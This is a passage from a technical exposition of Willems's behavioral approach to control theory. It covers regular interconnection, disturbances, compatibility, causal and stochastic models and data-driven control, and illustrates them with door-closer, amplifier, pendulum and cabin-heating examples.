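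Suppose the cart stands on a conveyor belt that moves it one meter per second, so that w₁(t + 1) = w₁(t) + u(t) + 1. If the controller has access only to u, two trajectories with the same u stay the same distance apart, so K must contain every copy of its trajectories shifted in position. With a position sensor, the linear controller u = −0.5w₁ makes the cart settle at 2. Making it settle at 0 requires a constant term in the controller, as in u = −0.5w₁ − 1. The paper proves in general that if a regular controller can stabilize a system, a linear controller is enough, but choosing the resting point may require constant terms.

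Engineers who design components separately can use an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must then guarantee. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) brought such contracts to linear systems, drawing on Willems's work. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) defines the composition of two contracts as the smallest contract that meets certain conditions. One condition is that any two components that fulfill their own contracts must, when joined, fulfill the composite contract. The implementability theorem starts from a known plant and a single exact target K, whereas a contract lets each team choose any component within the agreed limits.

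For nonlinear plants, *Behavioral Systems Theory Meets Machine Learning* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looks directly for the controlled behavior, a smaller behavior inside the plant's own. This behavior must exist, the manipulated variables alone must be able to bring it about, and every recent past that the plant allows must have a continuation in it. The last requirement would rule out the law w₂ = 0 for a cup of coffee that is still warm.

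To make the search practical, Yan and colleagues encode every short stretch of a trajectory by as many numbers as the plant's laws leave free. In a discrete-time model of a heated room, for example, two successive moments involve two temperatures and two heating rates. One equation relates these four values, so three numbers are enough. They prove that such a one-to-one encoding exists for a broad class of nonlinear systems and design a neural network to learn it. Their design conditions then yield a controlled behavior and a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity whose decrease proves stability. The control action follows from the encoding.

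## When does a controller leave the rest of the world free?

The implementability theorem allows some controllers that nobody could build. One example is a thermometer with the law w₂ = 0, which rules out every past in which the coffee was warm. In 1997 Willems defined two narrower kinds of interconnection. A loop with a microphone and a loudspeaker illustrates what they exclude.

The microphone picks up a sound y, the sum of the loudspeaker's sound u and a singer's voice d. An amplifier drives the loudspeaker. The laws of the plant and the controller are

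y = u + d, u = −ky,

and together they give (1 + k)y = d. For k = 1 this means y = d/2. The loudspeaker cancels half of the voice, much as noise-canceling headphones reduce street noise, and the singer can sing anything. For k = −1 the loudspeaker plays exactly what the microphone picks up. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the laws require d = 0, as if the amplifier could silence the singer. In a real hall the sound takes a moment to travel around the loop. A steady d then adds to y on every round, and the audience hears a howl.

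We can find the fault without knowing anything about the singer by setting d = 0, which reduces the plant's law to y = u. For k = 1 the controller adds a new law, u = −y, and only y = u = 0 satisfies both. For k = −1 the controller's law is u = y, which repeats the plant's law.

### Counting equations and states

Willems called the interconnection of a plant P and a controller C *regular* if their output numbers add up:

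p(P) + p(C) = p(P ∩ C).

Since p counts independent equations, this means no law of the controller repeats a law of the plant or follows from a combination of the other laws. With k = 1 the amplifier meets the condition, since 1 + 1 = 2. With k = −1 it doesn't, because the two laws together amount to only one equation. (If the controller has access only to some control variables, the full plant behavior takes the place of P.) A regular controller can't have more outputs than the plant has inputs, because there can't be more independent equations than variables.

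A *regular feedback interconnection* must also satisfy

n(P) + n(C) = n(P ∩ C),

so that the sizes of the smallest states add up too. The amplifier with k = 1 has no memory, and neither does its plant, so the count is 0 + 0 = 0.

The door closer satisfies only the condition on p. When nobody pushes the door, the laws of door and closer are

18θ'' − Fc = 0, 2θ'' + 72θ' + 80θ + Fc = 0.

The two equations are independent, so p is 1 + 1 = 2 for the combined system and the interconnection is regular. Regular feedback would also need n to be 4 for the combined system, since n is 2 for the door and 2 for the closer, but it is only 2.

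This explains why an installer has to line up the parts. According to Willems, a regular interconnection may require preparing the states of both systems beforehand, while a regular feedback interconnection can start at any moment, whatever the two systems were doing. Vinjamoor and Belur (2010), in *Impulse free interconnection of dynamical systems*, write that without preparation, switches spark and mechanical parts jerk. They mention that engineers often use lamps to judge when they can connect two electric generators.

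Vinjamoor and Belur give an algorithm that can determine whether a better closer would avoid the preparation, and answer similar questions, when the controller has access to all variables. It starts with any regular controller that produces the desired behavior and looks for a combination of equations in which the highest derivatives cancel. If the combination can replace one of the controller's equations, the controller gets a smaller state, and the search continues. If it could only replace an equation of the plant, which the designer can't change, the algorithm stops and no regular feedback controller exists.

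For the door, subtracting a ninth of the door's equation from the closer's gives 72θ' + 80θ + (10/9)Fc = 0, a closer without mass. This closer has one state variable instead of two, but the door's two states and the closer's one still add up to three, while the connected system has two. The search ends there because the next cancellation would have to change the door's equation. The states would add up only if the closer had no memory, so its law would have to be aθ + bFc = 0 with constants a and b. Such a closer can act as a spring but cannot damp the door.

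### Reading the equations as a loop

Regularity brings back part of the diagram that Willems had set aside. Willems proved that every regular interconnection can be read as a feedback loop: the variables can be divided so that some outputs of the plant are inputs of the controller, and the other way around. The proof uses a determinant. With d = 0, the coefficients of (y, u) are [1, −1] in the plant's law and [k, 1] in the amplifier's, so the determinant is

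1 · 1 − (−1) · k = 1 + k.

The product 1 · 1 multiplies the plant's coefficient of y by the amplifier's coefficient of u. Since both are nonzero, we can solve the plant's law for y and the amplifier's law for u, which gives the usual loop. The other product corresponds to a loop in which the plant determines u and the amplifier determines y. A nonzero determinant must contain at least one nonzero product, so a regular interconnection can always be read as at least one of these loops. With more variables, the same argument works with square blocks of coefficients. For k = −1, both products are nonzero but cancel, so we could still draw either loop, but its signals would have no unique solution.

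For the door closer, the determinant is 18ξ² + (2ξ² + 72ξ + 80). The first term corresponds to a feedback loop in which the door turns force into angle and the closer turns angle into force, which involves differentiating twice. The second corresponds to a loop in which the closer turns force into angle and the door turns angle into force, again differentiating twice. Willems called a feedback loop *singular* if it contains a transfer function that is not proper, as both of these do. The determinant also shows why the numbers of states don't add up. In both equations the second derivative is of θ, and a determinant never multiplies two entries from the same column, so its degree can't reach four. When the numbers do add up, some product in the determinant combines the highest degrees of both systems, and the corresponding loop has only proper transfer functions.

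In practice, the hardware often determines which variables are inputs. Belur and Trentelman therefore considered plants with given sensors and actuators. If a regular controller can produce an autonomous behavior, then so can a controller that takes the sensor readings as inputs and drives some of the actuators, leaving the rest free. This controller may have to differentiate the readings.

### What a regular controller must leave alone

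A behavior K is *regularly implementable* if some controller produces it through a regular interconnection. Belur and Trentelman proved that this is possible exactly when

N ⊆ K ⊆ P and K + P_contr = P,

where P_contr is the controllable part of P. The condition on N is the one for plain implementability. The new condition requires every trajectory of the plant to be the sum of a trajectory in K and one in the controllable part. Since a trajectory in the controllable part can always be steered to zero, this means that the plant can get from any of its pasts to a trajectory in K.

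In the example of the cart with the coffee, the controllable part contains every smooth path w₁ together with w₂ = 0. Suppose the controller has access to the motor, the position and the temperature. If K requires w₁' = −2w₁ and lets the coffee cool, adding the controllable part to K gives back all of P, so K is regularly implementable. If K also requires w₂ = 0, the sum contains only trajectories with w₂ = 0, not all of P, so no regular controller can produce K.

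If the plant is autonomous, its controllable part is zero and the condition becomes K = P, so a controller that satisfies it changes nothing. Belur and colleagues give the example w'' − w = 0, whose solutions combine e^t and e^(−t). Mathematically, adding a controller with the law w' + w = 0 leaves only the decaying solutions, but the controller cannot stop a solution that is already growing. The problem shows up in the number of equations, since the plant and the controller have one each but the combined system also has only one. If P is controllable, the new condition holds automatically and every implementable behavior is regularly implementable.

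With regular controllers only, the familiar conditions of control theory return. Belur and Trentelman compare what a designer needs in each case, where w stands for the variables to be controlled and c for the control variables:

| Goal | With any linear controller | With regular controllers only |
|---|---|---|
| A stable K | w is detectable from c | w is detectable from c, and P is stabilizable |
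| A K with any chosen characteristic polynomial | w is observable from c, and P is not autonomous | w is observable from c, and P is controllable |

When the plant is in Kalman's form, c is its inputs and outputs, and w is its state, the right-hand column gives the classical conditions for stabilization and pole placement. The theorem that poles can be placed anywhere, even in an uncontrollable plant, therefore depends on irregular controllers.

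### Disturbances that nobody modeled

Engineers usually design a stabilizing controller with the disturbances set to zero. In Belur and Trentelman's example of a car suspension, the disturbance d is the height of the road. A designer may assume a flat road for the calculation, but the finished suspension must not restrict which roads can exist.

They call a larger model an *extension* of the plant if it adds free variables d and reduces to the original plant when d = 0. They prove that an interconnection is regular exactly when, for every extension of the plant, d remains free after the controller is connected. A designer can therefore use the equations without disturbances to check whether disturbances would remain free, however they might enter.

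If the interconnection is regular, the equations of the plant and the controller are all independent. Independent linear differential equations have a solution for every smooth right-hand side. A disturbance only changes the right-hand sides of the plant's equations, so the disturbance remains free.

If the interconnection is irregular, some combination of the equations cancels to 0 = 0. This combination includes at least one plant equation, because the controller's equations are independent. If we add a separate disturbance to each plant equation and form the same combination, the left side is still zero but the right side contains disturbances, so the disturbances must satisfy an equation. For the amplifier with k = −1, the equations are y − u = d and u − y = 0, and adding them gives 0 = d.

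A regular controller can still cancel the effect of a disturbance completely. Suppose an ideal device with the law y = 0 replaces the amplifier. Then u = −d, so the microphone picks up nothing, even though the singer can sing anything. This interconnection is regular because the equations y = u and y = 0 are independent. Belur (2003), in *Control in a behavioral context*, describes the laws of a regular controller as "just enough" to control the plant without restricting any disturbance.

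The theorem has to cover every extension, because an irregular controller may leave some disturbances free. If someone bumps the cart, so that w₁' = u + d, the law w₂ = 0 for the coffee does not restrict d. But if a warm draft reaches the cup, so that w₂' = −w₂ + d, the same law forces d = 0. Julius and Belur, in *Behavioral control in the presence of disturbances*, study the case where the designer knows where the disturbance enters and only this disturbance has to stay free. Besides bounds like those for plain implementability, they require the laws of K to be independent of any plant laws that link the disturbance to w without involving c. The law w₂ = 0 fails this test when there is a draft but passes when the only disturbance is a bump. Passing it in that case seems too lenient, since the coffee was still warm, which is a reason to prefer the test that covers all extensions.

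The canonical controller for the cart fails the stricter test because it repeats the plant's law w₁' = u, so a bump would again have to be zero. Belur still defends irregular canonical controllers when another controller can implement the target K regularly, because K then keeps the part of the plant that control cannot change. This is a good reason to use the canonical controller for calculation, but the law u = −2w₁ is safer for hardware.

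Belur and Trentelman's theorem assumes that disturbances are smooth. A door that slams or a switch that closes can make a disturbance jump. Vinjamoor and Belur proved that if jumps are allowed, disturbances remain free in every extension exactly when the interconnection is a regular *feedback* interconnection. To see the difference, give the amplifier the law u' = y' + y. Without a singer, the laws allow only y = u = 0, so the interconnection is regular. With a singer, substituting y = u + d gives

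y = −d'.

Every smooth d is possible, but a jump in d requires an infinitely high spike in y. Counting the states reveals the problem in advance, because the amplifier has one state variable, u − y, and the combined system has none. An engineer would have to make sure that u − y is zero before switching the amplifier on.

### Three ways to keep a rod upright

Willems ended the 1997 paper with three ways to stabilize an inverted pendulum, the upright rod from an earlier section with the law x'' = 10(x − b). Two of them appeared there: nailing down both ends, and moving the base according to b = 1.2x + 0.3x', which is singular feedback because it differentiates the position. The third is regular feedback. For this rod, a suitable law is

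b' + 6b = 2.1x' + 6.6x.

Inserting it into the equation for the rod gives the characteristic polynomial ξ³ + 6ξ² + 11ξ + 6, with poles −1, −2 and −3. The counts are as follows:

| Controller | Outputs p | States n | Interconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 and b = 0 | 1 + 2, but only 2 together | 2 + 0, but 0 together | Not regular |
| b = 1.2x + 0.3x' | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1, but only 2 together | Regular |
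| b' + 6b = 2.1x' + 6.6x | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Regular feedback |

The two moving controllers respond differently to a faulty sensor. If the position reading suddenly jumps by a centimeter, the law b = 1.2x + 0.3x' requires the base to move infinitely far for an instant. The regular feedback law requires a sudden shift of 2.1 centimeters, which still strains the motor, but the model has a solution without a spike.

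Willems noted that the singular law can also be read as memoryless feedback of the rod's state. If a separate sensor measures the speed v = x', the law becomes b = 1.2x + 0.3v, which involves no differentiation, and the numbers of states add up as 2 + 0 = 2. The classification therefore depends both on how the rod moves and on which variables are available to the controller. Willems insisted that singular feedback is not necessarily objectionable, as the door closer shows.

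In 1997 Willems left open whether designers should rule out irregular controllers such as the nails, since neither nails nor nullators seemed unreasonable to him. Belur and Trentelman excluded irregular controllers because most plants are subject to disturbances that the design model leaves out, and an irregular controller would restrict some of those disturbances. For instance, if wind pushes the mass with a disturbance d, the rod obeys x'' = 10(x − b) + d, and the laws x = 0 and b = 0 force d = 0.

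But a nailed rod doesn't stop the wind. Its nail pushes back with a force F, which the model omitted. With F included, the law is x'' = 10(x − b) + F + d. The plant now has one equation in the three variables x, b and F, and the nails add two independent ones, so the interconnection is regular and F = −d. It is still not regular feedback, since the rod has to be upright and at rest when the nails go in. The objection to irregular control therefore shows that the model must include the force the nails exert, not that nails are ruled out. An amplifier with k = −1 has no such omitted force, so it cannot silence a singer.

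### Compatibility without equations

The numbers p and n exist only for linear behaviors. Julius and van der Schaft, in *Compatibility of Behavior Interconnections*, looked for a condition that also applies to nonlinear systems and to machines whose trajectories are strings of events. They started from the idea that connecting two systems should affect only their future.

The interconnection of two systems is *compatible* if they can switch to a common trajectory at the same time, whatever each did separately before. More precisely, for any allowed trajectory a of the first system and any allowed trajectory b of the second, there must be a time t and a trajectory w, allowed by both systems, such that the first can switch from a to w at t and the second can switch from b to w at t. The interconnection is *uniformly compatible* if such a w exists for every t. It is *weakly compatible* if each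 system may first go through a transition of its own, which Julius and van der Schaft describe as a preparation stage.

Two locks provide an example that needs no equations, inputs or outputs. Suppose that one lock can never close again once its bolt is open, and the other can never open again once its bolt is closed. If their bolts are joined, the locks still allow two trajectories, always open and always closed. But if the first lock is already open and the second already closed, they have no common future, and nothing done to the locks before joining them can change this. Their interconnection is therefore not even weakly compatible.

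For linear systems, Julius and van der Schaft relate uniform compatibility to the condition that the state sizes n add up. They also prove that every regular interconnection is weakly compatible. The door closer is an example, because someone can bring both parts to rest at the same angle before connecting them. The converse is false. If one system requires w₁ = w₂ = 0 and the other requires w₂ = w₃ = 0, both can be steered to zero, but their interconnection is not regular because both require w₂ = 0.

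Julius and van der Schaft prove that, when the controller has access to all variables, weakly compatible controllers can produce exactly the same behaviors as regular ones. The condition is again K + P_contr = P, so it has two independent justifications, one based on disturbances and one based on getting from the past to the future.

Preparation is easier if the controller is a controllable system, because it can then be steered from any of its own trajectories to one that the combined system allows. Julius and Belur prove that designers can require this and still place the poles anywhere with a regular controller, as long as the plant is controllable. The exceptions are plants that allow only the zero trajectory or every trajectory.

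The amplifier with k = −1 shows a gap in the original definition of compatibility. With d = 0, plant and controller both have the law y = u. Neither has any memory, so any past of the plant and any past of the controller can continue into a common future, and the interconnection is uniformly compatible even though it is not regular. The state sizes also add up (0 + 0 = 0), so regular feedback needs the condition on p as well. Vinjamoor and Belur mention in a footnote that such exceptions arise from equations without derivatives.

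Julius and Belur extended the definition to plants with disturbances. In their version, the disturbance continues along its own path while the other variables switch to their new trajectory. With k = 1, a singer can continue any song when someone turns on the amplifier, because y = d/2 and u = −d/2 satisfy both laws. With k = −1, the laws have no solution unless the singer is silent, so the interconnection is not even weakly compatible.

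## Where do one-way devices, causation and chance fit?

An amplifier passes a signal from its input to its output but not back, and Lorch and Tan object that Willems's definition of a system does not seem to capture this. An ideal amplifier with gain 10 obeys y = 10x, where x is the input voltage and y the output voltage. If we connect a 5-volt source to the output, then y = 5, and the amplifier's law requires x = 0.5, as if the source had driven the amplifier backward, but engineers would not expect to find half a volt at the input.

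A lever with one arm ten times as long as the other obeys the same law, y = 10x, for small movements x of the short end and y of the long end. The lever and the amplifier therefore have the same set of trajectories, but only the lever works in both directions. Pushing its long end by 5 millimeters moves the short end by half a millimeter.

### A finer model of the amplifier

Lorch and Tan also suggest a reply on Willems's behalf: y = 10x is not a physical law. His procedure would have a modeler tear the amplifier into transistors, and these into simpler circuit elements, which takes at least ten times as many components. A much smaller step is enough to test the reply. Wires carry currents as well as voltages, so suppose that

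V₁ = 10,000I₁, V₂ = 10V₁ + I₂,

where V₁ and I₁ are the voltage and current at the input, and V₂ and I₂ those at the output. If we connect a 5-volt battery to the output and nothing to the input, I₁ is zero, so V₁ is zero too, and a current of 5 amps flows into the output. The false prediction is gone.

The model is still not symmetric. Its first equation contains only input variables, and an ordinary source or load at the output adds a single law, which some value of I₂ satisfies whatever V₁ is. Restricting V₁ from the output would take a device that fixes both V₂ and I₂, like the nullator from an earlier section. The reply therefore supports the definition of a system, since the set of trajectories reflects the amplifier's direction once it includes the currents. But the finer model doesn't make the amplifier work in both directions, as a lever does, and an arrow from input to output describes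 a real property of it.

Willems accepted that some systems have a direction. Lorch and Tan list his examples: switches and other logic devices, controllers that turn sensor readings into actuator commands, devices that respond to external commands, and the reactions of people and animals. In the 1997 paper, Willems warned that input-output models tend to suggest a flow of signals that doesn't exist. But he answered "quite the contrary" to the suggestion that the input-output structure is never natural.

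A finer model helps less with people. Drivers brake when a traffic light turns red, but pressing the brake does not turn the light red. In principle, the physics of light, eyes and nerves explains why the influence runs only one way, but nobody can write down the equations. A modeler who describes a driver by the allowed combinations of lights and brake positions has to record the direction of influence separately.

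### Holding a variable in place

In his 2009 note, Willems criticized arrows more generally. He granted that they can help explain how parts of a complex system work, but attributed most of them to *post hoc ergo propter hoc* reasoning, the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first.

Many researchers who study causation also reject that inference. In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013), Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf note that an earlier event and a later one may share a cause. They base their causal arrows on *interventions*, in which someone forces a variable to take a value. In a *structural causal model*, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable has its own equation, which computes it from its direct causes. An intervention replaces the equation of the variable it sets and leaves the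 others alone, whereas interconnection keeps all the existing laws and adds new ones.

Suppose a cup of tea is x degrees warmer than the room, and a thermometer in the tea shows y. One model is

x' = −0.2x, y = x.

Suppose a cup of tea is x degrees warmer than the room, and a thermometer shows this difference as y. The model x' = −0.2x, y = x has the trajectories x = y = ce^(−0.2t), and so does the model y' = −0.2y, x = y. If someone jams the thermometer's needle at 5, the equation y = 5 replaces y = x in the first model, and the tea keeps cooling. In the second model, y = 5 replaces the equation for y', and the tea stays 5 degrees above the room. The two models therefore predict different effects of jamming the needle, even though they have the same behavior. Interconnecting that behavior with y = 5 gives neither prediction, because none of its trajectories has y = 5 at all times.

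So the set of trajectories is not enough to predict the effect of this intervention. The arrow from the tea to the thermometer also does not depend on one event coming before another, since in this model the tea's temperature and the thermometer's reading change at the same moment.

The reply within Willems's approach is similar to the one about the nailed rod in the previous section. The model left out the force F needed to jam the needle. With F included, the first model becomes x' = −0.2x, y = x + F, with F = 0 as long as nobody touches the needle. Replacing F = 0 with y = 5 now gives F = 5 − x, and the tea cools as it should. The second model becomes y' = −0.2y + F, x = y, which is a different behavior. The behavior predicts the effect of an intervention if it includes the variable through which the intervention acts.

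Mooij and colleagues describe interventions in a similar way. To hold a variable at a target value, they add components that monitor it and push back when it deviates. For someone who keeps the tea itself at 5 degrees, the equation becomes

x' = −0.2x + κ(5 − x),

where κ is the strength of the feedback. The tea settles at about 4.2 for κ = 1 and at 4.99 for κ = 100, and in the limit of infinite κ the old equation no longer matters. An intervention in Pearl's sense is thus the limit of a controller in Willems's sense. But the modeler still has to know which equation gets the extra term, and trajectories recorded without any intervention may not reveal this.

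### Laws at equilibrium

Even more information disappears when a model describes only the equilibrium that a system reaches. Suppose a thermostat raises the heat h for as long as the temperature T is below 1, and the room's temperature follows the heat:

h' = 1 − T, T' = h − T.

At equilibrium both rates are zero, so T = 1 and T = h. Another room might settle at 1 without a thermostat, with h now the reading of a slow meter on the wall:

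T' = 1 − T, h' = T − h.

This gives the same two equilibrium equations. But if an open window holds T at 0.5, the meter settles at 0.5, while the thermostat keeps raising the heat and never reaches equilibrium. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. For the thermostat, T = 1 has the label h, and T = h has the label T. Holding T at 0.5 replaces only the equation labeled T. The remaining equation, T = 1, contradicts T = 0.5, so the labeled equations correctly have no solution.

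*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) uses a common chemical reaction to show that labels are not always enough. An enzyme binds another molecule to form a complex, which then releases a product and the enzyme. The total amount of free and bound enzyme never changes, so the equilibrium depends on the starting amounts. If an experimenter holds all but one of the concentrations fixed, the remaining one settles at a value that doesn't depend on the starting amounts. Every structural equation must therefore leave out the starting amounts, so no structural causal model of these concentrations can predict the equilibrium that the undisturbed reaction reaches.

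Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models*, in which each law comes with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. The total amount of enzyme is constant unless someone controls the free enzyme or the complex. Supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. For a gas in a sealed container, the law relating pressure to temperature holds under every intervention. A structural model needs two copies of the gas law, one for each variable, and it lets an experimenter set both variables to values that violate the law. In a causal constraints model, such an intervention has no solution.

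Willems's interconnection treats the gas in the same way, because two systems with incompatible laws have no trajectory in common. A behavior is in effect a causal constraints model in which every law still holds after every intervention. That assumption suits the gas law but not a market with a fixed price, unless the model adds a variable for unsold goods or unmet demand.

Blom and colleagues prove that causal constraints models can describe the equilibria of a very wide class of systems under all interventions. But the general proof uses a separate constraint for each set of variables someone might control, so it guarantees little about how compact or informative the model is. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) reports that these models are equivalent to generalized structural equation models, which assign outcomes to interventions directly.

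*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) is the latest attempt to reconcile symmetric laws with arrows. Kalinin stores a law such as PV = nRT without a direction. An intervention then has to name both the variable it sets and the variable to solve for, because setting the first does not determine which other variable changes. For example, if the volume of a gas at 1 bar and 300 kelvins is halved while a water bath keeps the temperature constant, the pressure rises to 2 bars. If the pressure has to stay at 1 bar instead, the temperature must fall to 150 kelvins.

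In Willems's terms, the water bath is another system connected to the gas, and its law determines which variable responds. Kalinin likewise holds that the direction of Ohm's law depends on the kind of source in the circuit. They disagree about Newton's second law. Willems allowed either the force or the position to be the input, whereas Kalinin argues that calculating the force needed for a desired acceleration does not reverse the physical direction of cause and effect.

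Kalinin also discusses Pearl's objection that equilibrium laws need no special treatment because a deeper model of directed mechanisms can explain them. Kalinin agrees that there is a deeper level and identifies it with the differential equations. Feedback loops without delay then result from leaving time out of the model, at least for physical systems in which influences take time to spread. Both sides therefore appeal to finer models, Pearl to recover arrows and the other side to do without them. The thermostat partly supports Pearl, since its differential equations distinguish it from the meter but its equilibrium does not. In the tea example, however, adding the force on the needle was enough, without any arrows.

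### Probabilities for an open system

A behavior specifies which trajectories are possible but not how likely they are. Willems had doubts about the usual remedy of adding probabilities. In his 2009 note, he asked why a communication channel should corrupt digits with a fixed relative frequency, and complained that engineers seldom explain the physics behind their probabilities. He nevertheless extended his approach to chance in *Open Stochastic Systems* (2013). The paper starts from the standard definition of a probability space, which consists of a set of outcomes, a collection of *events* (the sets of outcomes that have a probability) and the probabilities themselves. Textbooks usually let every reasonable set of outcomes be an event, but Willems argued that an open system needs a *coarse* collection, with far fewer events.

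His main example is a warm resistor. In 1928 John Bert Johnson of Bell Labs observed that a resistor produces a current even when no voltage is applied, and Harry Nyquist traced this to the thermal agitation inside it. For a 2-ohm resistor, let

V = 2I + ε,

where the noise ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. In the plane of voltage-current pairs, the events are strips parallel to the line V = 2I. For example, V − 2I lies between −3 and 3 with a probability of 68 percent. But the model gives no probability that the current is between 1 and 2 amps, because this depends on what someone connects to the resistor. A deterministic system is an extreme case, whose only events are its behavior (with probability 1), everything outside it, the whole universum and the empty set.

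Now connect the resistor to a noisy source with the law

V = 10 − 3I + ε',

where ε' is independent of ε and has standard deviation 4. Both laws must hold, so 2I + ε = 10 − 3I + ε', which gives

I = 2 + (ε' − ε)/5, V = 4 + (3ε + 2ε')/5.

The current has mean 2 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²)/5 = 1. The voltage has mean 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The source's strips are parallel to V = 10 − 3I. A source strip and a resistor strip intersect in a parallelogram, whose probability is the product of the two strips' probabilities.

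This multiplication requires the two systems to be *complementary*, meaning that if two pairs of events have the same intersection, the products of their probabilities must be equal. The condition holds here because a parallelogram determines the strips that form it. It would fail for a source with the law V = 10 + 2I + ε', whose strips are parallel to the resistor's. Different pairs of parallel strips can have the same empty intersection, which would then have many different probabilities. The two equations also conflict, because together they give ε = 10 + ε', which two independent noises cannot satisfy.

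Two linear systems are complementary exactly when their interconnection is regular, meaning that the equations of one are independent of the equations of the other. This gives another reason to require regularity, because an irregular interconnection restricts disturbances and so cannot preserve the probabilities of two independent noise sources.

Once the resistor and the source are connected, every reasonable region of the plane has a probability. Willems called such a system closed, because another system that shares the same variables would assign a second probability to events that already have one. Only a system with trivial probabilities could still be connected to it. He concluded that the random vectors in standard textbooks describe closed systems, which he considered a serious limitation for modeling.

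### Observing a current and setting it

Measurements on the connected circuit depend on both the resistor's law and the source's. The best straight line for predicting V from I has a slope of 0.2, though the resistor's law has slope 2 and the source's has slope −3. Exactly the same distribution of measurements could come from a 1-ohm device whose noise averages 2 volts, connected to an 18-volt source with an internal resistance of 7 ohms.

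Willems proved that this problem is general for systems with normally distributed noise. Without further assumptions, the data are not enough to identify even the deterministic part of the system's law. Knowing the slope of the source's law is enough if the source varies sufficiently, and so is knowing that the resistor's noise averages zero. Economists who observe prices and sales only when supply equals demand have the same problem, and Willems thought they would need more elaborate, controlled experiments to separate supply from demand.

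The model of the open resistor also predicts what happens if someone replaces the source with one that supplies exactly 1 amp, which the measurements alone do not. The voltage is then 2 + ε, with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. Willems called this *constrained probability*. It differs from the conditional probability of V in the original circuit when I happens to be 1, which has mean 3.8 and standard deviation 2.4. The conditional mean is higher because 1 amp is an unusually low current in the original circuit, which suggests that the resistor's noise is high. When someone sets the current to 1 amp, its value gives no information about the noise.

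In general, conditioning on a set S gives an event E the probability P(E ∩ S)/P(S), so S must be an event with a probability. Constraining the outcomes to S instead gives E ∩ S the whole probability P(E). This works if events with the same intersection with S have the same probability, and it is useful mainly when S is not an event. The difference between conditioning and constraining closely resembles Pearl's distinction between observing a variable and setting it, but here it requires no causal arrows, only a model of the resistor that is separate from its surroundings.

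One-way devices also test this idea. In *Constrained Probability*, Willems considers a channel that transmits a 0 or a 1 and sometimes changes it. If both digits have the same error rate of, say, 10 percent, the model needs only two events: output equals input, with probability 0.9, and output differs from input, with probability 0.1. Setting the input gives the right probabilities for the output. But the model treats the two ends alike, so setting the output to 0 would make the input 0 with probability 0.9, which is the same problem as with the backward amplifier.

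For channels with unequal error rates, Willems added a latent variable that records what the channel would do with each digit. If a 0 arrives wrong in 10 percent of cases and a 1 in 20 percent, the probabilities are as follows:

| Response of the channel | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always delivers 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Delivers both digits correctly | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Reverses both digits | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
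| Always delivers 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

A modeler can still constrain the input but cannot constrain the output to 0, because with probability 0.08 no input produces a 0. The more detailed model thus has a direction, as the amplifier did once its model included the currents. The modeler also has to set the input before eliminating the latent variable. Eliminating the variable first leaves only the empty set and the set of all outcomes as events, so the error rates are lost.

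### Random processes without a starting point

Willems's 2013 paper deals with outcomes at a single time, and he called the extension to dynamics urgent. His example was Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle that random impacts push around. Textbooks require the particle to start at 0. Willems thought this requirement unnecessary, since the theory is about the particle's movements and need not assign probabilities to its position.

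Baggio and Sepulchre (2017), in *LTI Stochastic Processes*, made the extension for linear, time-invariant systems in discrete time. They assign probabilities to sets of whole trajectories and show that, under a completeness condition, the laws have the form R(σ)w = e, where σ shifts a sequence by one time step, R is a polynomial matrix as before, and e is an ordinary random process. For instance, the law w(t + 1) − w(t) = e(t) describes a random walk without a starting point. The law gives probabilities only for the walk's steps, not its position, because adding any constant to w gives another trajectory with the same steps. Baggio and Sepulchre prove that the event collections of two independent processes are complementary exactly when all the rows of their two matrices are independent, again the condition for regular interconnection.

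Later work has placed these systems within category theory. *A Category for unifying Gaussian Probability and Nondeterminism* (2022) combines normally distributed noise with variables about which nothing is known, and relates the result to Willems's linear systems. *A Categorical Treatment of Open Linear Systems* (2024) proves that the systems it composes are complementary in Willems's sense, so composing them corresponds to interconnecting them as he defined it.

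*Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems?* (2022) takes a different approach, defining stochastic behaviors for prediction and control from measured data. Its method of representing random variables also loses some information about events, and the paper leaves open how this loss relates to Willems's coarse events.

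## Can recorded trajectories replace the equations?

The methods described so far start from a plant's equations. Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018) point out in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control* that finding these equations is often the slowest and most expensive part of control design. Willems's definition of a system suggests using recorded data instead. If a system is a set of trajectories, a measured trajectory is already part of it, and for linear systems one short recording can determine the rest.

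This idea is the main reason interest in the behavioral approach has recently revived. It belongs to *data-driven control*, the design of controllers from measurements. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) calls a method *indirect* if it estimates a model from the data and then designs a controller for that model, and *direct* if it designs the controller from the data without estimating a model.

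### Five hours in a cabin

Suppose that a cabin loses half its warmth every hour. Let u(t) be the heat that an electric heater supplies during hour t, and y(t) the number of degrees by which the cabin is warmer than the outdoors at the end of that hour. In suitable units,

y(t + 1) = ½y(t) + u(t + 1).

An engineer who doesn't know this law records five hours, with the heater on only during the third:

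| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The recording contains four overlapping windows of two hours each. Writing each window as a column gives the *Hankel matrix* of depth 2:

| | Hours 1–2 | Hours 2–3 | Hours 3–4 | Hours 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, first hour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y, first hour | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| u, second hour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
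| y, second hour | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Any two-hour trajectory of the cabin consists of four numbers that satisfy one equation, so the set of these trajectories has dimension 3. The matrix also has rank 3. Its first column is six times its last, but the first three columns are independent, since only the third has heat in the first hour and only the second has heat in the second hour. Every two-hour trajectory is therefore a weighted sum of recorded windows.

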